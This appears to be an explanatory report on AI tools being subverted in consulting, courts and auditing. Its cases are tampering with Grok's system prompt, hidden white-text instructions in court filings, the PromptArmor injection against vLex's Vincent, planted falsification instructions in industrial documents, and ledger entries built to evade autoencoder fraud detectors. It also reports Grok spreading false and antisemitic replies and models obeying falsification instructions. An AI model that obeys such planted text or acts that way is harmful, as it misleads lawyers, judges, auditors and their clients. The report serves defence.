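Wharton advises giving prompts access controls, version history and audit trails, and making sure the firm can restore an earlier version. For a tool like Lilli, access control would mean that only a few named people could edit prompts, and the search feature could not. Version history would mean that each edit creates a new numbered version, with its author and approver, and that nobody can delete the old ones. A hash can then confirm that the live text matches the approved version. These measures will not detect instructions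 hidden in documents or saved in an assistant's memory, because those reach the model by other routes.

The tool should also store the prompt's version number with every answer. Suppose a firm discovers that someone altered a prompt on 3 March and that the change stayed in place until 20 March. With version numbers, the firm can find every answer produced with the altered prompt and reopen the advice that relied on them. Without them, it has to reconstruct the list from dates and guess which assistants used that prompt.

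CodeWall later reported flaws at McKinsey's two main rivals, but did not claim in either case that it could rewrite an assistant's prompt. At Boston Consulting Group, its agent could have altered workforce and market data that feeds the firm's advice, according to CodeWall's *How We Hacked BCG's Data Warehouse*. At Bain, a login left in a public file led to write access across 11 databases and read access to a system prompt, according to *How We Hacked Bain's Competitive Intelligence Platform*.

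### Two unapproved edits to Grok

Grok is a chat assistant that also replies to posts on the social network X. SpaceX has since bought xAI, and the business took the name SpaceXSI in October 2026, according to *Теперь не SpaceXAI, а SpaceX Super Intelligence* (2026) on the Russian technology site iXBT.

In February 2025, users of X found a new instruction in Grok's system prompt to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. They could find it because xAI let them view the prompt. Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder, said an employee had added the instruction without asking anyone, believing it would help. He said the company removed it as soon as people pointed it out (Nolan, 2025, *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*).

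Openness exposed the edit only after it had gone live, though Babuschkin took the episode as a sign that the system was working. He also said that code reviewers had missed the change, according to eWeek, so xAI's existing review step had failed.

The second edit was much cruder. At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025, someone changed the prompt of the Grok bot that replies on X so that it would give a specific response on a political topic. Grok began to bring up the false claim of a "white genocide" in South Africa in answer to unrelated questions. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports that one user had asked how many times HBO had renamed its streaming service and another had asked about a baseball player's salary. Users posted the replies, and the broadcaster CNBC got similar ones when it tested Grok. The fault lasted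 several hours, according to heise online's *Manipulation of the system prompt*.

xAI said that whoever made the May edit had got round its review process for prompt changes, according to Neowin (2025). It did not name the person or explain how they had done it. More careful reviewers might have stopped the February edit, but they could not have stopped one that never reached them. That takes a technical control, such as software that refuses to load a prompt without a recorded approval.

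When some people asked Grok what its instructions were, it replied that its prompt told it to accept the "white genocide" narrative as real, even when the question was about something else. *xAI blames unnamed unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing white genocide into conversations* warns that a model's description of its own instructions is unreliable because the model can hallucinate. An attacker could also add a line telling the model to deny any change. A firm that suspects tampering should therefore read the stored prompt instead of asking the assistant.

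### Whether xAI's remedies worked

After the May edit, xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site where programmers share files and the history of edits to them. It also promised extra checks to stop employees from changing a prompt without review, and a round-the-clock team to deal with bad answers that its automated systems missed.

The remedies faced a test within two months. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July 2025, a software update reactivated a set of discarded instructions, and Grok began to praise Hitler and post antisemitic replies. The update was live for 16 hours, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025). xAI traced the behaviour to a few lines, including one describing Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". By xAI's account this was an accident rather than tampering, but it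 was still a fair test because the remedies ought to catch wrong instructions however they got there.

The prompts xAI published did not match the instructions Grok was following. Willison noted that the line about offending people appeared nowhere in the history of the published prompts. xAI was updating the GitHub copy by hand, which Willison called "clearly not adequate". He suggested updating it automatically whenever a new prompt goes live.

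The review of prompt changes may never have applied, since the old lines arrived with a software change. Monitoring worked a little better. xAI said it noticed the bad replies on the morning of 8 July and immediately started to investigate, but the old lines, active for 16 hours from 11 p.m. the night before, stayed in place until about 3 p.m. that day. Overnight monitoring is of limited use unless someone on duty can switch the bot off.

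The prompt was probably not the whole cause. Willison quotes the programmer Ian Bicking, who argued that a small change to the prompt could not push other companies' models this far. Maginative's *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes for Grok's antisemitic rants that praised Hitler* (2025) reports that Musk said he had spent several hours trying to solve the problem through the system prompt, and that he blamed the underlying model. A well-trained model may refuse an outrageous instruction, but it has much less reason to refuse one about how to weigh commercial risk, because operators routinely give such instructions for legitimate reasons.

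xAI did keep publishing. In November 2025 it was regularly releasing the full text of prompts for several Grok products, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025), while OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta released none for their leading systems. The collection was still online about a year after xAI created it, as SourcePulse's *grok-prompts* shows. But in January 2026, while Grok was producing sexualised images of women and children, the published safety guidelines were two months old, according to Ars Technica's *Grok assumes users seeking images of underage girls have "good intent"*. A file that old may mean that xAI had changed nothing, or that it had changed the live prompt and not the public copy. Outsiders cannot tell which. They cannot judge the extra review checks either, because xAI never specified them.

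The prompts that AI developers publish reveal little about the tools that professional firms build, because companies that build on a model write their own instructions. Anthropic has published the prompts for its own Claude apps since August 2024, but the Future of Life Institute points out that these do not apply to the programming interface, which other companies use to build on the model.

A consulting firm is unlikely to publish its prompts. Bain's contained more than 18,000 characters of the firm's methods and database details, according to CodeWall. But a firm could let its staff read the current prompt and see what changed since the last version. They might catch edits that reviewers miss, as readers did with the February edit to Grok. Few people would read a prompt as long as TaxBot's, but a list of the week's changes might take a minute to read.

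### A smaller edit to a consulting tool

The May edit to Grok was easy to notice because it made Grok bring up one inflammatory subject in public replies about baseball and television. An attacker who wanted to influence a consulting firm's advice would keep the tool's answers on topic and change how it weighs the evidence.

In an invented example, a client asks whether to buy a competitor for $100 million. The purchase will be worth $130 million to the client if the two businesses combine well and $60 million if they do not. The firm's research puts the chance of failure between 20% and 50%. The approved system prompt tells the assistant to use the cautious end of any range. Someone changes "the cautious end" to "the midpoint".

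If p is the chance of failure, the expected value of the purchase, in millions of dollars, is

V = 130(1 − p) + 60p = 130 − 70p

| | Approved prompt | Altered prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of failure used, p | 50% | 35% |
| Expected value, V | $95.0 million | $105.5 million |
| Gain or loss at a price of $100 million | −$5.0 million | +$5.5 million |
| Recommendation | Do not buy | Buy |

Every figure in the altered answer comes from a real document, and the citations are correct. The midpoint is also a respectable assumption, so a partner who reviewed the draft would see nothing strange. But the firm had decided to use a more cautious assumption, and someone else reversed that decision.

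The edit also leaves most answers unchanged. With either version of the prompt, the assistant recommends buying at any price below $95 million and does not recommend it above $105.5 million. The answer changes only between those prices, where the decision is close and a client most needs advice.

Suppose a firm's staff send its assistant 500,000 prompts a month, roughly Lilli's volume. If one prompt in a thousand asks for a recommendation of this kind, and the edit reverses one recommendation in ten, the altered tool gives 50 wrong recommendations a month, spread among tens of thousands of consultants. Hardly any consultant would see more than one, and none would have the approved prompt's answer for comparison. A consultant who received a wrong recommendation and asked again after someone had restored the prompt would get the opposite advice, and might well attribute the change to the ordinary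 variability of language models.

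## Hidden instructions in court filings and legal documents

A litigant can hide instructions for AI tools in a filing, which the court and the opposing lawyers have to read. This doesn't require access to an AI company's systems, unlike changing an assistant's stored instructions, as someone did at xAI. In 2026 courts in Brazil and Connecticut punished people who tried to hide instructions in filings.

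### One text on the page and another in the file

A PDF can hold an image of a page and a separate layer of text that lets people search the document and copy from it. In *Are We Reading the Same Brief?*, Louisiana appeals judge Schlegel warned in November 2025 that a litigant could use the text layer to give a court's software instructions that the judge never sees. The simplest way is to type a sentence in white on a white background, so that it is in the file but invisible on the page.

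*Quando a petição vira armadilha*, written by Sagin for the bar association of the Brazilian state of Mato Grosso, explains that most AI tools extract a document's stored characters rather than view the page as an image. The colour, size and position of the letters therefore matter little, and white text reaches the model in the same form as black text. Anyone can see roughly what the model receives by copying the whole document and pasting it into a plain text editor.

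Instructions can be hidden in many other ways. CIJMG's *O fenômeno do prompt oculto como nova modalidade de litigância de má-fé* (2026), a technical note for judges in the state of Minas Gerais, lists tiny fonts, text underneath other elements, zero-width characters and the file's properties. It also lists image captions, bibliographies and the last pages of long documents, where a fully visible instruction can go unread.

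As with the job applicant's CV, the model may follow the hidden sentence, because it cannot reliably distinguish instructions from material to analyse, or it may ignore it. Newer models resist simple injections better than older ones, according to Sagin, though none is immune. Controlled experiments are needed to measure how often such attempts succeed, because the court cases cannot show this.

### Parauapebas: a fine for two lawyers

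On 12 May 2026 a labour judge in Parauapebas, in the Brazilian state of Pará, fined two lawyers for hidden white text in a claim they had filed. Their client, who drove farm machinery, was suing his employer for overtime and other pay. The text was an instruction for any AI that read the claim to contest it superficially and not challenge its documents, whatever other command the AI received.

Brazil's labour courts use an AI system called Galileu to help draft decisions. Galileu detected the white text while processing the claim, and the court then changed the font colour to read it, according to Folhapress' *Juiz pune advogadas que usaram comando oculto de IA para manipular decisão* (2026). The ruling, as reported in TNOnline's *Advogadas são multadas por tentativa de manipular IA para obter vantagem*, says Galileu also raised an alert and blocked the suspect content. Sagin doubts that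 Brazilian courts' systems generally filter out hidden text, because the public documentation describes human review and logs instead. Both can be right if Galileu has a check that other courts' tools lack.

The fine was 10% of the amount in dispute, or about R$84,250 (roughly US$16,000), which is half the legal maximum. The judge did not punish the client, since drafting a claim is the lawyer's job. Brazilian procedure normally leaves it to the bar to punish lawyers, but the judge held that this protection does not cover sabotage. The employer had never filed a defence, so no AI could have weakened one, but the judge considered the offence complete once the lawyers filed the document.

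The lawyers deny bad faith. In a statement quoted in O Liberal's *OAB do Pará suspende advogadas que usaram 'código invisível' para enganar IA*, they said they wanted to protect their client from AI, and that the command concerned the defence, which lawyers write, and not the judge's decision. The command's wording supports the second point, because contesting a claim is the defendant's task. But the excuse is weak, because if the employer's lawyer had drafted the defence with an AI tool that obeyed the command, the employer would have received poor advice from his own lawyer without either of them knowing why.

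The state bar suspended both lawyers for 30 days on 14 May. Veja's *Justiça* reports that one of them had her suspension reversed because she had not worked on the case. This might also help her challenge the fine, which the judge imposed on both women as signatories. Veja's *Justiça dos EUA cita caso brasileiro sobre tentativa de manipular inteligência artificial* reports that the two were still hoping for a reversal in October. By early December 2026, no appeal ruling on the fine had been publicly reported.

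Other Brazilian courts have found similar text. The Tribunal Regional do Trabalho da 5ª Região, a labour appeals court, found that an appeal ended with white text asking for every request to be granted. In another case, an appeal judge in Paraíba refused to suspend fines of R$32,800, according to PB Agora's *Caso inédito* (2026). *Moraes multa advogado por comando oculto para influenciar IA do STF* (Bernardes, 2026) reports that Supreme Court justice Alexandre de Moraes fined a lawyer R$5,000 in October after the court's security system found a hidden command in the header of a filing. The command was to refuse all commands, so it would more likely have stopped the AI tool from working than changed its conclusions.

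### Elliott: a judge reading on paper

Matthew Elliott was representing himself in a Connecticut lawsuit against the New York Bariatric Group. On 24 July 2026 he filed a motion for default, which asks the court to rule against an opponent who has failed to take a required step. According to Lee and Wood (2026), in *The Court Prompt Injection Was the Harmless One*, the motion had additional text at the top and bottom. The court's ruling of 6 August, quoted in Berman's *Court Sanction for Plaintiff’s Use of Prompt-Injection*, describes this text as white and in "tiny-point type". The text was an instruction to any AI reviewing the motion to agree with it and to treat a clerk's earlier decision against Elliott as an error.

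Judge Walter M. Spader Jr. found the message without software, when he noticed unusual white space while reading the filings on paper, according to Bush and Gray (2026) in *AI Prompt-Injection Hacking Creates Emerging Legal Risks*. He ordered Elliott to explain himself and warned him not to conceal text. Elliott hid text again anyway, and on the morning of the hearing he filed a document with a hidden greeting saying he hoped nobody could see it. The law firm Alston & Bird notes that the later messages were nonsense rather than instructions to an AI.

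Elliott said he had been auditing the court. Some orders consisted of the single word "DENIED", and he wanted to know whether anyone was reading his filings. He described the later messages as a joke. Spader did not find this credible, and noted that Elliott could have addressed any AI in plain words that everyone could see and answer.

The court does not use AI to review filings, so the hidden text affected no decision, but Spader imposed sanctions for the attempt. He compared it to an ex parte communication, a private approach to a judge that the other side cannot answer. He wrote that a filing's integrity depends on the premise that "what the reader sees is what the filer wrote". He had little precedent and cited the Parauapebas decision in support, after translating it with Google's Gemini.

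Elliott must now file on paper instead of electronically. Spader chose this sanction as the narrowest one that would reliably work, and Elliott can still pursue his case and use AI to prepare it. Filing on paper also removes instructions hidden in white text, because they don't show up in print and so won't appear if the court later scans the pages. An instruction in ordinary black type would still get through.

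### Vincent: a false login window

Vincent is an AI research assistant for lawyers made by vLex, whose platform serves more than 200,000 law firms, bar associations and governments, according to Lee and Wood. In December 2025 the security company PromptArmor tested whether a document could be used to attack a lawyer through Vincent. The researchers prepared the kind of legal study a lawyer might find online and hid in it, in white text, a quotation from an invented witness. The quotation contained web page code, according to PromptArmor's *Screen takeover attack in vLex (legal AI acquired for $1B)*.

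They uploaded the study and asked Vincent to list its direct quotations. Vincent's list included the hidden one. The user's browser then ran the code in the answer instead of displaying it as text. The code covered the chat with a website that the researchers controlled, which looked like vLex's login screen. A lawyer who typed a password there would have sent it to the attacker.

The researchers also made Vincent's answers run scripts in the user's browser. An attacker could have used such a script to take over a logged-in session and reach client data. Because vLex stored the chats, the script could run again whenever the user reopened the conversation. vLex fixed the problems before PromptArmor published its findings.

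In this test, Vincent supplied the quotations the user wanted, and the browser treated the hidden text in them as a command. PromptArmor calls the attack prompt injection, but the model only had to copy the hidden text, so telling it to ignore instructions in documents would probably have made no difference. vLex could prevent the false window by making sure that the browser displays the model's answers as text and never runs them.

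PromptArmor advises firms to ban uploads from unverified websites and to restrict who can open collections that contain untrusted documents. Restricting access limits how many colleagues one malicious file can affect. The upload ban helps little in litigation, where the least trustworthy documents come from the opponent and a lawyer has to read them.

### Comparing the three cases

Lee and Wood argue that the three attacks were essentially the same, and that the outcome depended on whether anything checked the document before it reached the model and on what the model could do with its output.

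| | Parauapebas | Elliott | Vincent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screening | Galileu flagged the text and blocked it | No software, but the judge noticed it on paper | None |
| What the tool's output could do | Help a judge draft a decision | Nothing, as the court used no AI on filings | Run as code in the user's browser |
| Effect of the hidden text | None | None | A false login window |

They conclude that the courtroom attack was by far the least dangerous of the three. This is true of the Connecticut court's own systems, but the opposing lawyers receive the same filing and may well summarise it with AI. Spader himself warned that an opponent's documents, a witness statement or an expert report could carry hidden text. A client's risk from the other side's filing depends on the tools their own lawyer uses.

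It is also unclear how much harm the screening in Parauapebas prevented. The command was about writing a defence, which a judge would not ask Galileu to do. Galileu detected the text, but it is unknown whether the tool would otherwise have followed the command.

What a tool can do with its output is a good guide to the risk of stolen passwords and data, but less so to the risk of bad advice. A summary that can only appear as plain text is harmless to the computer, but it can still mislead a lawyer, who then passes the mistake on to a client.

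### Why a duty to check the output is not enough

A Connecticut rule of June 2026 requires people who use AI to prepare court filings to verify its output. The rule addresses the familiar problem of AI tools inventing citations. Bush and Gray report that the state's Supreme Court sanctioned a lawyer over such citations that same month.

Spader argued that a rule of this kind does not cover what Elliott did, because it protects the court from filers who trust AI too much, and Elliott was trying to corrupt other people's AI tools. Elliott could have verified every citation in his motion and still hidden instructions in it. Spader wrote that the drafters had not imagined such conduct, so he relied on the duty of candour and the court's inherent power to protect its own proceedings.

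This reading of the rule is convincing. Lee and Wood go further and tell firms that reviewing the output cannot show whose instructions the model followed. They recommend checking documents as they come in. This advice is sound, but they undervalue output review, which can catch some of the damage even when it does not reveal the cause.

Suppose a lawyer asks an AI tool to summarise a contract that the other side has drafted. Ten points in it matter to the client, and one of them is that the client's liability has no upper limit. The lawyer can measure the summary in two ways:

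accuracy = true points in the summary ÷ all points in the summary

completeness = important points the summary reports correctly ÷ all important points in the contract

Hidden text could make the tool state that liability stops at $1 million, or it could make the tool leave liability out.

| | Untouched summary | False statement | Omission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points in the summary | 10 | 10 | 9 |
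| True points | 10 | 9 | 9 |
| Accuracy | 100% | 90% | 100% |
| Completeness | 100% | 90% | 90% |

A lawyer who checks each statement in a summary against the visible contract will discover that the $1 million limit does not exist. The lawyer would find nothing wrong this way with the summary that omits liability, because all nine of its statements are true. To notice the omission, the lawyer has to read the contract and look for terms missing from the summary, which is the work the summary was supposed to save.

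The command in Parauapebas was meant to produce this kind of omission. A defence that fails to challenge the claimant's documents may contain no false sentences. CIJMG is therefore too optimistic when it tells judges that reading the AI's text critically neutralises any injection that gets past the filters.

An easier safeguard is a fixed list of points that every summary of a certain type of document must cover. For a contract, the list would include liability, termination and deadlines. If the summary has nothing on liability, the lawyer will notice and read the clause itself. The list will not help with an unusual clause that isn't on it. An omission is also only weak evidence of tampering, since models leave things out even when nobody has tampered with them.

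According to Alston & Bird, Spader wrote that lawyers and people who represent themselves must know and review what they feed into AI tools, as well as the tools' output.

### The Brazilian courts' notes and screening protocol

CIJMG issued its note on 5 May 2026, a week before the Parauapebas ruling. It distinguishes careless use of AI, such as citing invented case law, from deliberate prompt injection, which it treats as bad-faith litigation and possibly a crime. CIJMG suggests that judges ask a party whether its filing contains a hidden prompt before fining it for an offence against the dignity of the court, because the law requires a prior warning.

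The note also offers judges a defensive prompt for their AI tools. The prompt tells the model to disregard instructions from the parties, report any it finds and state whether it obeyed them. Grok's unreliable descriptions of its own prompt are a reason to treat that last answer with caution. More worryingly, the prompt directs the model to draft a section that fines the responsible party the maximum amount and refers the lawyer to the bar, even though the note says elsewhere that judges must never let AI weigh evidence or decide the merits. A party may also have filed somebody else's document without knowing about the hidden text.

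A federal appeals court, the Tribunal Regional Federal da 5ª Região, produced a more detailed protocol. The courts of Acre adopted it in July along with the Minas Gerais note, and CIJAC's *Adesão à Nota Técnica CIJMG nº 19/2026* (2026) reproduces it. The protocol is a long prompt that a lawyer or judge pastes into an ordinary AI assistant at the start of a session. It works in this order:

1. The user supplies the case documents, ideally with markers showing where each one begins and ends and who filed it.
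2. The model treats everything in them as material to analyse, even if a passage claims to come from the court or the software's developer.
3. It looks for warning signs, including orders addressed to an AI, requests to reveal its instructions, invisible characters and suspicious citations.
4. It grades what it finds. For a serious sign, such as an order to decide the case a certain way, it withholds the draft until the user confirms.
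5. Before delivering a draft, it checks whether the work matches the user's request or has drifted towards something the documents suggested.

The protocol is free, and users can adopt it without waiting for their supplier to add a filter. But it is itself a prompt, so it has the same weakness it is meant to guard against. An attacker can also read it, including the exact phrase that switches it off. The model should accept that phrase only from the user, but it may mistakenly accept it from a document.

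CIJAC's document acknowledges other limits. The protocol will raise some false alarms and miss some real attacks, and sophisticated attackers can get round many known defences. Some models follow it better than others. The protocol also works only on the text that the software extracts from a file, so it may miss material in the hidden layers of a complex PDF.

Text extraction usually discards the colour of the letters, so the model may notice that a sentence sounds like an order but cannot tell that it was in white text. The invented witness in the Vincent test gave no orders, so a hidden quotation containing an ordinary false statement could pass through the protocol as evidence.

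### What a check for white text can miss

Detecting hidden text reliably means examining the file before the model receives it. Bush and Gray recommend comparing the visible page with the extracted text. Software can do this by converting each page to an image and reading it with optical character recognition (OCR), which identifies letters by their shapes. Words that are in the extracted text but not in the image may be hidden. This is better than searching for white letters, which would flag white headings on dark banners, though they are visible, and miss pale grey letters on white, which may not be.

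Some hidden text is harmless, since scanned documents often have an invisible text layer that makes them searchable, and other documents contain hidden descriptions for blind readers. Suppose a court receives 10,000 filings, ten of which contain hidden instructions. A check that catches nine of the ten and wrongly flags 2% of the rest will produce about 209 flags, of which only nine, or 4%, will be correct. Bush and Gray therefore treat a flag as a reason for someone to look at the document. Drafting a penalty at that stage, as the Minas Gerais prompt does, would mean accusing many innocent people.

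Another approach is to give the model only the text that OCR recognises in an image of the page. Thomson Reuters' *When a filing says one thing to the judge* states that the company's legal assistant, CoCounsel, handles Word and PDF files this way, so that invisible text never reaches the model. Bush and Gray write that OCR may still pick up white or tiny text. Thomson Reuters has the better argument for pure white text on a white background, because the image contains no letters to recognise, but software could read very small or faint letters that a person could not. OCR can also introduce errors by misreading a figure in a poor scan.

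If the tool removes the hidden text without reporting it, the lawyer may never learn that the other side tried to interfere. Keeping the original file and showing the lawyer what the tool removed would preserve the evidence for the court.

Comparing a document's text layer with its page images doesn't catch an instruction printed in ordinary black type on page 180 of an appendix, because the two match. Running OCR doesn't stop it either, because OCR reads the instruction correctly and the model still receives it. Only the document's length hides the instruction, and long documents are the ones lawyers most want AI tools to read for them.

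## False entries in compliance documents and accounting ledgers

A chemical supplier writes the safety sheet that its customer's AI tool reads, and a company keeps the accounts that its auditor's tool examines. In both cases the party being checked supplies the material, much as a litigant supplies filings to the other side. The supplying party can add an instruction for the model, as the litigants in Brazil and Connecticut did with hidden text. It can also enter false information, which contains no unusual sentence for a filter to detect.

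### Planted instructions in industrial paperwork

*When the Spec Sheet Lies* (Watson, Bücheler and Richards, 2026), a study from Purdue University, tested five language models on turning source documents into the structured records that companies file or pass on. The study covered six tasks, each with five artificial documents that the researchers edited by hand to look realistic.

| Task | What the model had to produce | Attack success rate |
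|---|---|---|
| Product data | A standard digital record, from a datasheet | 70.4% |
| Quality control | An inspection report, from an inspector's notes | 70.4% |
| Hazard classification | A summary of a chemical's hazards, from the supplier's safety data sheet | 64.0% |
| Maintenance | A work order, from sensor logs and technicians' notes | 64.0% |
| Procurement | A compliance record, from a supplier's quote | 62.8% |
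| Customs | A tariff code and restricted-substance flags, from a shipping manifest | 59.0% |

Each planted instruction told the model to do one of five things: override part of its task, suppress information that belonged in the record, falsify a true fact, break the required format or leak confidential details. The researchers put the instruction at a random place in the source document or at the end of the prompt. They gave each instruction a recognisable marker, such as a phrase the model was to insert, and scored the results with a program that searched the output for it. The attack succeeded in 1,953 of 3,000 trials, or 65.1%.

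Falsification was the most successful type of tampering in every task, with success rates from 74% in procurement to 97% in maintenance. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, followed every falsification instruction. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet followed 45% of them, but no more than 5% of any other type. Watson and colleagues suggest that a falsification looks like normal work, because the model only has to accept that a figure is wrong and correct it, while an order to ignore earlier instructions is easier to recognise.

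The overall rate of 65.1% depends heavily on the choice of models. Three of the five were small open models, and the attacks succeeded against them in 84% to 90% of trials, compared with 55.8% for GPT-4o and 10.7% for Claude Sonnet. All the models except Claude date from 2024 or earlier, so the overall rate is a poor estimate for a firm that uses a current leading model. The rate also depends on where the instruction was placed. A supplier usually controls only its own document, and instructions placed there succeeded in 57.0% of trials, compared with 73.2% for instructions at the end of the prompt.

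### From a wrong record to a wrong declaration

In customs, the tariff code determines the rate of duty. If the correct code for a $200,000 shipment carries a 12% duty and a planted instruction makes the AI tool give a code with a 2% duty, the importer declares $4,000 in duty instead of $24,000 and unknowingly makes a false declaration. A missing restricted-substance flag could be worse, since the goods might enter the country without a required permit.

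A safety data sheet contains instructions for storing and handling a chemical. If an AI summary of the sheet leaves out that a solvent is flammable, warehouse staff may store it near a heater. The supplier's original sheet still has the warning, but the staff may only see the summary.

The Purdue experiment cannot show how often errors like these would get through at a working firm, because no human or other software checked the outputs. A customs clerk would notice a phrase announcing a successful injection, and a filing system might reject a nonexistent tariff code, but a believable wrong code would be harder to catch. The researchers also did not check whether the models' records were correct when nobody attacked them, so the effects of the attacks cannot be compared with the models' ordinary mistakes.

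The scoring is another weakness. In one procurement task, Claude Sonnet refused to change a price to $0.01 and kept the true quote of $11,040, but mentioned the false price in a warning. If the program searched the whole output for that price, it would have counted the refusal as a successful attack. In another run, Claude warned that a confidential reference number looked out of place, but leaked the number by repeating it.

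The paper also has smaller inconsistencies. It describes three wordings of each instruction, which would make 4,500 trials rather than 3,000, and it gives two different version numbers for Claude Sonnet. Neither affects the main finding that falsification worked best, but both are reasons not to rely on small differences between the tasks.

Watson and colleagues recommend comparing the output with several sources of truth. In their falsification trials, the true figure was still in the document, so a careful reading of that document alone would have revealed the change. If a supplier writes only the false figure, the document contains nothing to contradict it.

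### When the model simply believes the document

A false statement may be enough to mislead a model, without a planted instruction. Balakavi (2026), in *Persuaded, Not Informed*, gave models transcripts of sales calls and asked whether each deal met the selling company's requirements. In 31 of the 100 calls, the salesperson said the price or timetable was fine when company records showed it was not. In one, the order was $1,400 over budget and needed three days to install instead of the promised one. Seven models accepted between 87% and 97% of these deals.

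It is a little unfair to call the models misled, because they had only the transcript and no price list to check the claims against. In Balakavi's remedy, the model extracts the products, budget and deadline from the transcript, and ordinary code compares them with the company's price list and installation policy. This caught between 81% and 90% of the bad deals.

Giving the model the records as extra text worked much less well. One inexpensive model's accuracy fell from 41% to 18% because it began to reject good deals as well as bad ones. Stronger models needed less help. Claude Sonnet 5 was right 76% of the time when it compared the figures itself, and 80% when code compared them. The sample is small and comes from sales, but the method would suit any field where the rule is exact and someone other than the interested party keeps the records.

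Current models are less likely to take a client's word in an audit. Wang (2026), in *Do Social Influence Pressures Move LLM Agents?*, had models act as an auditor reviewing a manufacturer's reserves, the money it sets aside for expected losses. In every case, the company had recorded less than the auditors expected. When management offered only an explanation, OpenAI's GPT-6 models kept their estimates at the auditors' figure, and the other models stayed close to it.

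Management's documents had much more influence. When given a signed agreement, a schedule of later events and an approval memo, most models moved their estimates between 20% and 70% of the way towards management's figure. GPT-6 Astra moved the furthest, by 70% on average. In a case where the company had recorded $850,000 and the auditors expected about $1.95 million, a move of that size would lower the estimate to $1.18 million.

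This is a sensible response if the documents are genuine, and Wang did not test forgeries. But all three documents came from management, and the models could not check them with anyone else, so a client who forged them convincingly might get the lower figure accepted.

### How an autoencoder flags a journal entry

Auditors also look for fraud in journal entries, the individual records of transactions in a company's ledger. A large ledger has hundreds of thousands of entries, so software picks out the ones to examine. Traditional software applies fixed rules, such as flagging entries posted late at night. An autoencoder is a neural network that instead learns the ledger's common patterns. It compresses each entry into a few numbers, then tries to rebuild the entry from them. Because it has so few numbers to work with, it rebuilds entries poorly when they don't fit those patterns. The difference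 between the original and the rebuilt entry is called the reconstruction error.

Consider an invented contractor who charges $4,000 for every three days of repairs. Each entry has an amount a, in thousands of dollars, and a number of days d. A very simple autoencoder could compress the two into one number:

z = 0.8a + 0.6d

It then rebuilds the amount as 0.8z and the days as 0.6z. The reconstruction error E is the average of the two squared differences:

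E = ½[(a − 0.8z)² + (d − 0.6z)²]

| Entry | z | Rebuilt entry | E |
|---|---|---|---|
| $4,000 for 3 days | 5 | $4,000 for 3 days | 0 |
| $8,000 for 6 days | 10 | $8,000 for 6 days | 0 |
| $8,000 for 1 day | 7 | $5,600 for 4.2 days | 8 |

If the auditor sets the threshold at 1, the tool flags only the last entry. Bills for $8,000 and jobs lasting one day may both be common, but the combination is strange. A rule based only on the amount or only on the number of days would miss it.

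In *Detection of Anomalies in Large-Scale Accounting Data using Deep Autoencoder Networks*, Schreyer, Sattarov and colleagues (2017) applied this method to two real ledgers. They described each entry with hundreds of yes-or-no values, such as whether it used a particular account, and compressed these to three numbers. Their score also reflected how rare each value was. In a ledger of 307,457 lines with 95 artificial anomalies, the best network flagged 482 lines, including all 95 anomalies. The smallest network had to flag 19,233 lines to find them all.

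That saves an auditor a lot of time, but the researchers knew where the artificial anomalies were and kept only networks that found every one. An auditor who doesn't know where the fraud is cannot choose a network this way.

A low error is also weak evidence that a transaction took place. An invoice for $8,000 and six days of repairs has an error of 0 even if the contractor never came. A low error doesn't guarantee that an entry is normal, either. Bouman and Heskes (2025), in *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable*, found that autoencoders can perfectly rebuild anomalies far outside the normal data. In the example, a bill for $800,000 and 600 days also has an error of 0 because it keeps the usual ratio.

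### Making false entries look ordinary

A fraudster can train a neural network on normal accounting entries and use it to generate false ones that resemble them. Schreyer, Reimer and colleagues (2019) demonstrated this in *Adversarial Learning of Deepfakes in Accounting* with an adversarial autoencoder, a network trained in competition with a second network. They assumed an insider who can export and post entries at the company but has no access to the auditor's software.

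The first network places each past entry at a point on a two-dimensional map and learns to rebuild entries from their positions. The second network trains the first to arrange the points in a chosen pattern, here 25 clusters. Each cluster matched a business process, such as incoming invoices or automatic payments. Moving across a cluster changes only one detail, such as the amount. The second network also scores how typical each position is. The insider looks for high-scoring positions that give the desired details and turns them into entries.

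The paper describes two uses. In the first, the insider replaces a suspicious entry with smaller generated ones. The example is an invoice for $47,632.45 at a company where anything above $25,000 needs approval. Five generated entries add up to the same total, and the largest is $19,052.98, so a rule that looks for single large invoices does not flag them.

An insider can also keep the suspicious entry and surround it with similar ones. A payment of $8,920 to a rarely used account stands out less among 15 other payments of about that size to the same account. If the auditor trains an autoencoder on this ledger, the model learns from the extra entries that payments to this account are normal. The insider has then poisoned the auditor's model without tampering with it directly.

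The 2019 paper is best read as an early demonstration. Schreyer and colleagues gave examples but did not test how many of the generated entries audit software would miss. Splitting an invoice is also an old trick that needs no neural network, and a search that adds up similar invoices from the same supplier would find this split. The 15 extra payments also create a new problem for the insider, because the ledger records roughly $120,000 as paid, and the bank will have no record of it unless the money left the company.

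### What later tests found

Later researchers measured evasion directly, mostly in lending and card payments. *Foe for Fraud* (2025) found that small changes to a transaction can mislead card-fraud detectors, and that changes designed for one model can also work on another. An attacker might therefore be able to test changes on their own detector without access to the real one.

*FraudBench* (Zeng, Bi and colleagues, 2026) shows that a test can easily understate this danger. An attacker who alters a loan application has to keep it plausible. For example, the instalments must still match the loan. When the researchers altered applications freely and then discarded the impossible ones, an average of only 3.7 successful attacks remained. When they kept the arithmetic consistent from the start and changed only what a borrower could control, they got about 2,832. On a set of online payments, however,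 limiting attackers to the fields they could control greatly reduced the number of successful attacks. Data that an attacker cannot alter can help a detector, but how much it helps depends on how far the detector relies on it.

For ledgers, the best recent evidence concerns detectors' blind spots rather than deliberate evasion. In *Machine learning for journal entry testing*, Gronewald, Scherer and Mehdiyev (2026) planted five types of anomaly in four companies' real ledgers and compared nine detectors. On the largest ledger, with about 280,000 postings, three detectors, including an autoencoder, performed almost perfectly by the usual measure. About 98 of the first 100 postings they ranked for review were planted anomalies. But nearly all of these were of one type, postings to an account the company had never used. An insider who kept to existing accounts would have had a good chance of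 staying out of the first 100.

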